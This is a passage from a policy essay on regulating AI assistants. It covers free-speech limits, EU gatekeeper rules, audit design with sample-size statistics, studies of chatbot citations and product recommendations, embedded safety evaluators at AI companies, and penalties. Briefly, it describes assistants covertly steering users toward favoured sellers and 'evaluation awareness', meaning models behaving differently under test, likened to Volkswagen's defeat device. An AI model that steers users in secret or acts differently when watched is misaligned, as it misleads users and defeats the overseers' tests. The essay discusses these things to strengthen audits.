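A duty of neutrality between businesses is more open to a First Amendment challenge, because it changes which seller the assistant recommends. Eugene Volokh and Don Falk argued in 2012, in a paper commissioned by Google, that a search engine has a First Amendment right to choose its results, and a federal court cited the paper two years later. The draft rule is safer where it requires labels on paid placements, which prevent deception, and where it requires providers to offer every shop the same technical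 connection, which is a commercial arrangement. The riskiest part requires a provider to justify its ranking criteria, because a regulator would then be judging whether a recommendation was good. The legislature should base that part on competition and consumer protection, with evidence that hidden payments distort recommendations, and should not mention diversity of views.

A duty to explain rankings could be challenged as too burdensome. The appeals court that blocked Florida's law thought explaining millions of decisions a day would be too much for platforms, while the court that upheld Texas's law thought platforms could expand the complaint systems they already had. In *Moody* the Supreme Court left the matter to further proceedings. The draft rule for sellers requires less than either state's law, since a provider owes an explanation only after a seller shows that the assistant has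 treated it worse than a similar seller.

Political neutrality is the hardest duty to impose on a private assistant in the United States. A rule requiring the phone assistant to describe both sides of a dispute would probably fail under *Moody*. A rule requiring equal help with users' own letters and speeches has a better chance of surviving, because the user is the one speaking and the rule resembles one guaranteeing access to a typewriter. A requirement that the manufacturer publish its standing political instructions might also survive if the burden were small. A statute could still require the benefits assistant to be neutral, because the government would be limiting its own speech.

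The duty not to manipulate is safest from a free speech challenge where the conduct it bans is closest to fraud. In South Carolina's case against TikTok, the judge wrote that the First Amendment does not protect "knowing misrepresentations in commerce". A ban on false claims about a seller, or on hiding a sponsor's role in a recommendation, therefore has a firm basis. The rule that an agent must buy the cheaper of two identical pairs of headphones also has a firm basis, because it governs what the agent does with the user's money.

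Other parts of the duty go further than fraud law, because they cover an assistant that misrepresents nothing but waits until an owner is tired to make a true offer. American courts allow limits on truthful commercial speech if the limits directly serve a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary, so the legislature would need evidence that such timing harms people. Courts protect political appeals to guilt or fear much more strongly, so an American version of the duty should apply to purchases, claims and other transactions, but not to political persuasion.

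### Selling a model is different from speaking to a user

A duty to sell a model to application makers on equal terms interferes with speech less than a duty about what an assistant says, because the developer is supplying an input. *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) supports this distinction. The Associated Press sold news to its member newspapers, and its rules helped those members keep their competitors from joining. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the rules violated competition law and that the First Amendment was no defence, but the Associated Press could still decide what news to report.

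Anthropic could likewise have been required to sell Claude to Windsurf on the same terms as to other coding applications, while keeping its own rules on what Claude will write. But the precedent concerned an agreement among competitors, and American courts seldom make a single company deal with its rivals, so this duty needs a statute.

Selling a model as an input to other companies' applications doesn't entirely remove the speech problem, because the model still composes the answers. If a law dictated how Claude must discuss immigration, it would raise the same problem whether the answers appeared in Anthropic's own application or another company's. Drafters should separate terms of sale from rules about answers, and expect rules about answers to face the same scrutiny for models as for applications.

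### The European route

The EU chose legislation after finding competition cases too slow. The European Commission ruled in 2017 that Google had unlawfully favoured its own comparison-shopping service, and the EU's highest court did not uphold the decision until 2024. *EU Big Tech Laws* (De Streel, 2026) adds that competition law deals poorly with structural barriers such as economies of scale, and that its enforcers often lack the means to monitor remedies. The Digital Markets Act instead imposes 22 obligations on gatekeepers in advance. The EU's General Court has confirmed that the Commission need not define a market or prove dominance to apply the Act.

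Article 6(5) comes closest to the draft rule on recommendations. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products and services above similar ones from other firms, and it must apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. The Act's definition of ranking includes the prominence that a virtual assistant gives to goods or services, even if it presents only one result. An assistant that names a single taxi firm is therefore ranking taxi firms. Other provisions prohibit some forms of bundling and require gatekeepers to let users uninstall applications, change defaults and choose from a list of alternatives.

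The Act would cover much of the phone assistant's conduct if the Commission designated it, but the Commission has not designated any virtual assistant. Even if it did, the ban on self-preference would clearly cover the manufacturer's own shop but might not cover a delivery firm in which the manufacturer holds only a small stake. A separate right to fair terms of access for businesses applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to virtual assistants.

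The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections, media pluralism and fundamental rights. If they recommend content, they must also offer an option that does not rely on profiling the user. These duties will apply to ChatGPT's search function, but they do not require neutral answers. A provider could identify political slant as a risk and choose its own way to reduce it.

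De Streel argues that the two laws share several core features of public utility regulation and may be an emerging form of it, although nobody designed them that way. The resemblance is clearest in the Digital Markets Act, which places special duties of access and fair treatment on a few intermediaries that others depend on. The comparison is weaker for individual users because neither law sets prices or gives a person a general right to an account. A benefits claimant would gain almost nothing from either law.

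A 2014 EU directive on payment accounts gives people legally resident in the EU the right to open a basic bank account, and a bank needs a recognised reason to refuse. A duty on unavoidable AI services to serve people could follow that model.

European law also protects free speech, but it permits more regulation of balance. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the closure of a television channel that had repeatedly broken a rule requiring politically balanced news. A legislature could cite that case to support neutrality duties for an unavoidable assistant, but it would still have to show that the duties were necessary and proportionate. Millions of private conversations are also much harder to inspect than a broadcaster's news bulletin.

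When a public body requires people to use an assistant, a statute and the contract can together secure all three duties. The ways to secure them vary more for assistants and models that private companies sell.

| Duty | Best route | Main obstacle in the United States | Main obstacle in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| To serve users | New statute | No existing law creates a general right to service | The Digital Markets Act chiefly protects businesses and competition |
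| To sell models on equal terms | New statute | Courts seldom make a company deal with its rivals | The Act does not list foundation models |
| Neutrality between businesses | Statute in the US, the Digital Markets Act in the EU | Ranking may be protected speech | No virtual assistant is designated |
| Political neutrality | Disclosure law in the US, new legislation in the EU | *Moody* bars rebalancing viewpoints | The duty must be necessary and proportionate |
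| Not to manipulate | Consumer law, extended by statute | Protection grows as the ban moves away from fraud | The AI Act's ban requires significant harm |

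## How to test compliance and enforce the duties

If a statute forbids a phone assistant to favour its maker's shop, a single recommendation of that shop doesn't prove a breach, because the shop sometimes has the best offer. A regulator has to compare many of the assistant's answers with those an unbiased assistant would give. If they differ, the regulator also needs the power to find out why and to make the provider correct the problem.

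### The audit procedure

Suppose a regulator suspects that the assistant favours the manufacturer's shop when people ask for a kettle. It could test this in six steps:

1. State the breach as a measurable difference. Here, the assistant would be recommending the manufacturer's shop more often than an independent shop with the same offer.
2. Choose a baseline. If five shops make equally good offers, an unbiased assistant should pick each about 20% of the time.
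3. Build pairs of requests that differ in one feature. In one arm of the test, the assistant sees an offer under the name of the manufacturer's shop. In the other, it sees the same price and delivery time under an independent shop's name.
4. Randomise the order of the shops and of the requests, since models tend to favour the first option in a list.
5. Repeat the test with many different requests, because an assistant's answers vary.
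6. Compare the two rates, and ask the provider to explain any difference that is too large to be chance.

The independent shop should be about as well known as the manufacturer's. Otherwise the test might detect the preference for famous names found in the skincare experiment. An outside tester usually can't change the offers a live assistant receives, so the provider would have to supply a test version. Without one, the regulator must look for real offers that happen to match, which takes longer and makes the results easier to dispute.

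The same steps work for the other duties. The mirrored political prompts described earlier are paired requests, and the experiments on manipulation compared people's choices with and without an instruction to persuade. For the benefits assistant, a tester could invent two claimants with identical circumstances, one of whom makes typing errors, and check whether the assistant tells both about housing benefit. The result is easier to judge than in the kettle test because the law determines what each claimant should receive.

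### How many trials a test needs

Suppose the assistant recommends the manufacturer's shop 30% of the time, against an expected 20%. In a small test, luck could produce a gap of that size or hide it. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). Each arm then needs about

*n* = [1.96√(2 × *q*(1 − *q*)) + 0.84√(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² / (*a* − *b*)²

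trials, where *a* and *b* are the two rates and *q* is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 0.3 and 0.2, the answer is about 293 trials in each arm. To detect a rise from 20% to only 25%, each arm would need about 1,100, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Repeated answers to the same prompt are not, since a prompt that leads to the manufacturer's shop once will probably do so again. If the tester runs each prompt *m* times and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of *r*, the number of trials must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so each arm needs about 1,084 answers from 109 prompts.

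Asking 293 different prompts once each would give the same precision with about a quarter of the answers. At this correlation, a tester would need at least 88 prompts in each arm, no matter how many times each one was repeated. These figures assume that the two arms use different prompts. If both use the same ones, as in the kettle test, differences between prompts partly cancel out and a smaller test may be enough.

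A regulator should also decide in advance how large a difference matters. With 100,000 independent answers in each arm, a gap between 20% and 20.5% would be statistically significant but too small to justify a fine. A regulator that tests 20 product categories should expect about one false positive even if the assistant is unbiased in all of them, so it should repeat a test before acting on the result.

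### The French study of cited sources

Arcep and PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on digital platforms, ran an audit called IMPACTIA between February and September 2025. They asked Mistral, Gemini and Perplexity 800 questions on politics, science, history and general knowledge. They put each question to each service 20 times, ten of them with a request for sources, and collected 16,000 answers per service and about 200,000 citations in total.

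The three services cited 9,206 websites, but the top 2% of these received 49% of the citations, and Wikipedia was the most cited site on all three. PEReN did not analyse the variety of a search engine's results in the same way, so the study cannot establish whether the AI services offer more or less variety than a search engine. Without that comparison, a regulator could not use the 49% figure to prove a breach.

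The study also examined whether the services favour media companies that partner with their providers. On current affairs, partners' sites received between 0% and 3% of citations when the user did not ask for a particular outlet. When the user asked for the partner, its share was 3.5% for one service, 5.9% for another and up to 12% for the third. PEReN drew no firm conclusion, because some of the partnerships might not have started or might cover other products.

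A partner's share of citations is hard to interpret without knowing how often the service would have cited it anyway. A better test would compare the partner's share before and after the deal, both at the service that signed it and at one that did not. Suppose a newspaper's share rises from 1% to 3% at the first service and from 1% to 2% at the second. The deal then probably accounts for about one percentage point of the rise, and the rest may reflect the newspaper's coverage that year.

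### The September 2026 audit of product recommendations

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, tested what shoppers see. They took 117 shopping questions that people had typed into chatbots and sent each one three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, without logging in. They also sent the questions to Google Search, to see its AI Overviews, and to the programming interfaces (APIs) that software developers use to access OpenAI's and Google's models. Their 1,755 attempts, made from connections in the Netherlands, produced 1,536 answers.

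ChatGPT used first-person statements of preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT's recommendations also varied the most. On average, two of its answers to the same question had 18% of their products in common, compared with 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

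This instability makes it hard to prove a breach with screenshots. A shop that is missing from one answer may appear in the next, so a provider can truthfully say it could not reproduce the omission. The audit did not test whether OpenAI or Google favours its own products or partners, so it is more useful as a guide to method than as evidence about neutrality.

### How audits go wrong

Many researchers test APIs because software can easily send them thousands of requests and specify which model answers. But when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to the ChatGPT website and the API almost simultaneously, the two answers shared on average only 12% of their cited websites. For Gemini, the figure was about 15%. Random variation explains only part of this difference, since two answers from the ChatGPT website shared 26% of their cited websites, and two from Gemini's shared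 30%. The French study used only APIs, so its results may not describe what ordinary users see.

Neither study tested people with a personal history, so an assistant that steered only users with debts could pass both. A regulator could create test accounts that differ in one respect, such as a month of conversations about unpaid bills, and compare the offers each receives. It could also ask volunteers to donate their conversations, although volunteers may not be typical users.

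Providers change their models often. If a tester ran one arm in March and the other in April, an update might have caused the difference. The tester should therefore alternate between the arms over a short period. The law could also make providers keep earlier versions for a year, so that both sides can rerun a disputed test.

A provider might also recognise the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model might behave differently under test even if nobody programmed it to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of testing only a finished model. Regulators should test through ordinary accounts, using questions that real people have asked, and compare the results with the provider's records of real conversations.

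Testers can also miss influence that comes from outside the model. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined public servers that supply AI agents with tools, such as product searches. Only 0.57% of the 101,363 servers that could be inspected showed evidence of advertising. But just 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements the servers returned carried an explicit label, so an assistant could pass on a paid suggestion without any sign that it was paid for. The study first repeated each query unchanged to measure ordinary variation, and the advertisements stayed almost the same. Changing only the user's purpose, for example from general interest to buying, reduced the overlap by about 40 percentage points.

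Finally, the provider may dispute the baseline. The phone manufacturer might say its shop deserves 30% of recommendations because it delivers sooner. The paired test avoids most of this argument, since delivery time is the same in both arms. If the regulator has to rely on real offers, it should publish its baseline and invite objections before it runs the test.

### Public reports and complaints

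The cheapest way to enforce a duty is to publish the results of tests. Arcep says that few indicators exist of things like the diversity of an AI service's sources, and recommends that independent bodies develop and publish them. Common measures would stop each provider from choosing the test on which it does best. Publication is most useful to people who can switch providers. It might still help benefits claimants, who can't switch, if bad results embarrass the benefits office into changing its contractor.

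Complaints work well when people know that something has gone wrong. A claimant who loses access to an account notices at once, and a small independent body could order the office to restore access within days. Complaints work much less well against hidden steering, which most people in the bookseller experiment failed to notice. A regulator should treat complaints about steering as a reason to run a test, and should not take their absence as evidence of good conduct.

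### Inspectors with inside access

An outside test can reveal a difference but usually not its cause. In the September audit, the ChatGPT API found an average of 37 web pages for each question and cited about three of them. Nobody outside OpenAI can see why it cited those pages. An inspector inside the company could read the assistant's standing instructions, the ranking formula and the commission contracts.

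In late 2026 two AI companies began admitting outside evaluators to their offices. These evaluators mostly study whether models are safe to develop, not whether they treat shops or claimants fairly, but the terms of their access are a useful guide to what an inspector would need.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR has six people at Anthropic and that the company cannot veto what they publish. However, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

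That power mattered in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the missing material. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

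OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail:

- the pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI must approve the staff who take part;
- Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it;
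- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally;
- Transluce takes no fee, and can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions;
- a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms of the arrangement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), prevent Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee tells Apollo that the company ignored a problem, that account might therefore have little effect on the published report.

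OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to speak to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) likewise says there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them.

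Voluntary access is a weak way to enforce a legal duty, even though these evaluators may find problems that no outsider could, because the company being inspected decides what they examine, what they can access and how long they stay. A statute should let inspectors choose their own staff, demand any relevant record and interview employees in private. The company could keep trade secrets out of the published report, but not from the regulator or a court. A levy on all regulated companies could pay for the inspectors, so that no inspector depended on the company being inspected.

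For the phone assistant, the most useful records might be the manufacturer's own experiments. If the manufacturer tested two versions, found that one earned more commission while customers returned more of their purchases, and released that version anyway, that would be better evidence of steering than the answers to thousands of test questions about kettles.

### Fines, refunds and licence conditions

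A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose hidden favouritism earns the phone manufacturer €40 million and the regulator detects one such case in four. The fine must then exceed €160 million. A maximum based on turnover can reach that level for a large company. The Digital Markets Act, for example, allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

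A fine paid to the government does not compensate the people who lost money, and a statistical test seldom identifies them. Suppose the assistant sent 300,000 buyers to the manufacturer's shop in a year, and an unbiased assistant would have sent 200,000. Nobody can tell which 100,000 buyers it misdirected. If each misdirected buyer overpaid by €6, the total loss was €600,000, and the manufacturer could refund €2 to all 300,000 buyers. The refund should be automatic, because hardly anyone would file a claim for €2. The shops that lost those sales may have lost much more, and should be able to sue using the regulator's findings.

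Benefits claimants need their claims restored more than they need a refund. If the assistant wrongly tells someone not to apply for a benefit of €800 a month and she discovers the mistake three months later, the office should pay her €2,400 and correct her record. She should not have to prove which part of the software failed.

Licence conditions can prevent harm instead of punishing it. The regulator could require the manufacturer to repeat the kettle test before each major update and submit the results. To limit the risk of regulatory capture, the regulator should impose these conditions only after finding that a service is practically unavoidable, not as a requirement for entering the market.

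Withdrawing a licence is a poor threat when people depend on the service. If a regulator shut down the benefits assistant, claimants would suffer before the contractor did. The regulator should instead be able to suspend a single function (such as paid placements), restore an earlier version, or put another company in charge of the service.

### What a utility commission can do that a consumer agency cannot

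Most American states have a commission that supervises electricity, gas and some other utilities. These commissions' powers vary by state and industry, but they differ a good deal from those of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

| Matter | A typical utility commission | The FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and terms | Approves many of them before they take effect | Mostly acts against deceptive or unfair practices afterwards |
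| Refusal of service | Can order a utility to serve a customer | Has no general power to do so |
| Quality | Sets standards and requires regular reports | Can demand information, but sets no general standards of service |
| Ending a service | Often has to give permission | Has no general power to prevent it |
| Breaches | Can often order refunds or penalties | Usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on deception |

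The difference comes from their purposes. Sitaraman lists continuity, reliability and universal access among the aims of utility law, and none of these is the FTC's job. Some consumer agencies elsewhere have stronger powers. Since April 2025, the British CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court. But it does not supervise a service's daily operation as a utility commission does.

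Continuous supervision has drawbacks too. A commission's approval can protect a practice that some users dislike, as it did with the streetcar radios. American courts also generally refuse to award damages over a utility's price once a regulator has accepted it. A statute on AI services should therefore state that the regulator's approval of a test or a ranking method does not prevent users from claiming compensation later.

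A legislature could give an existing regulator the power to inspect, order service, set standards and require refunds, rather than create a new commission for a handful of services. In the United States, Congress should be careful about adding AI assistants to the Communications Act as common carriers. The FTC's main statute excludes common carriers regulated under that Act, at least when they act as carriers, so the change could remove AI assistants from the FTC's authority just as their new duties began.
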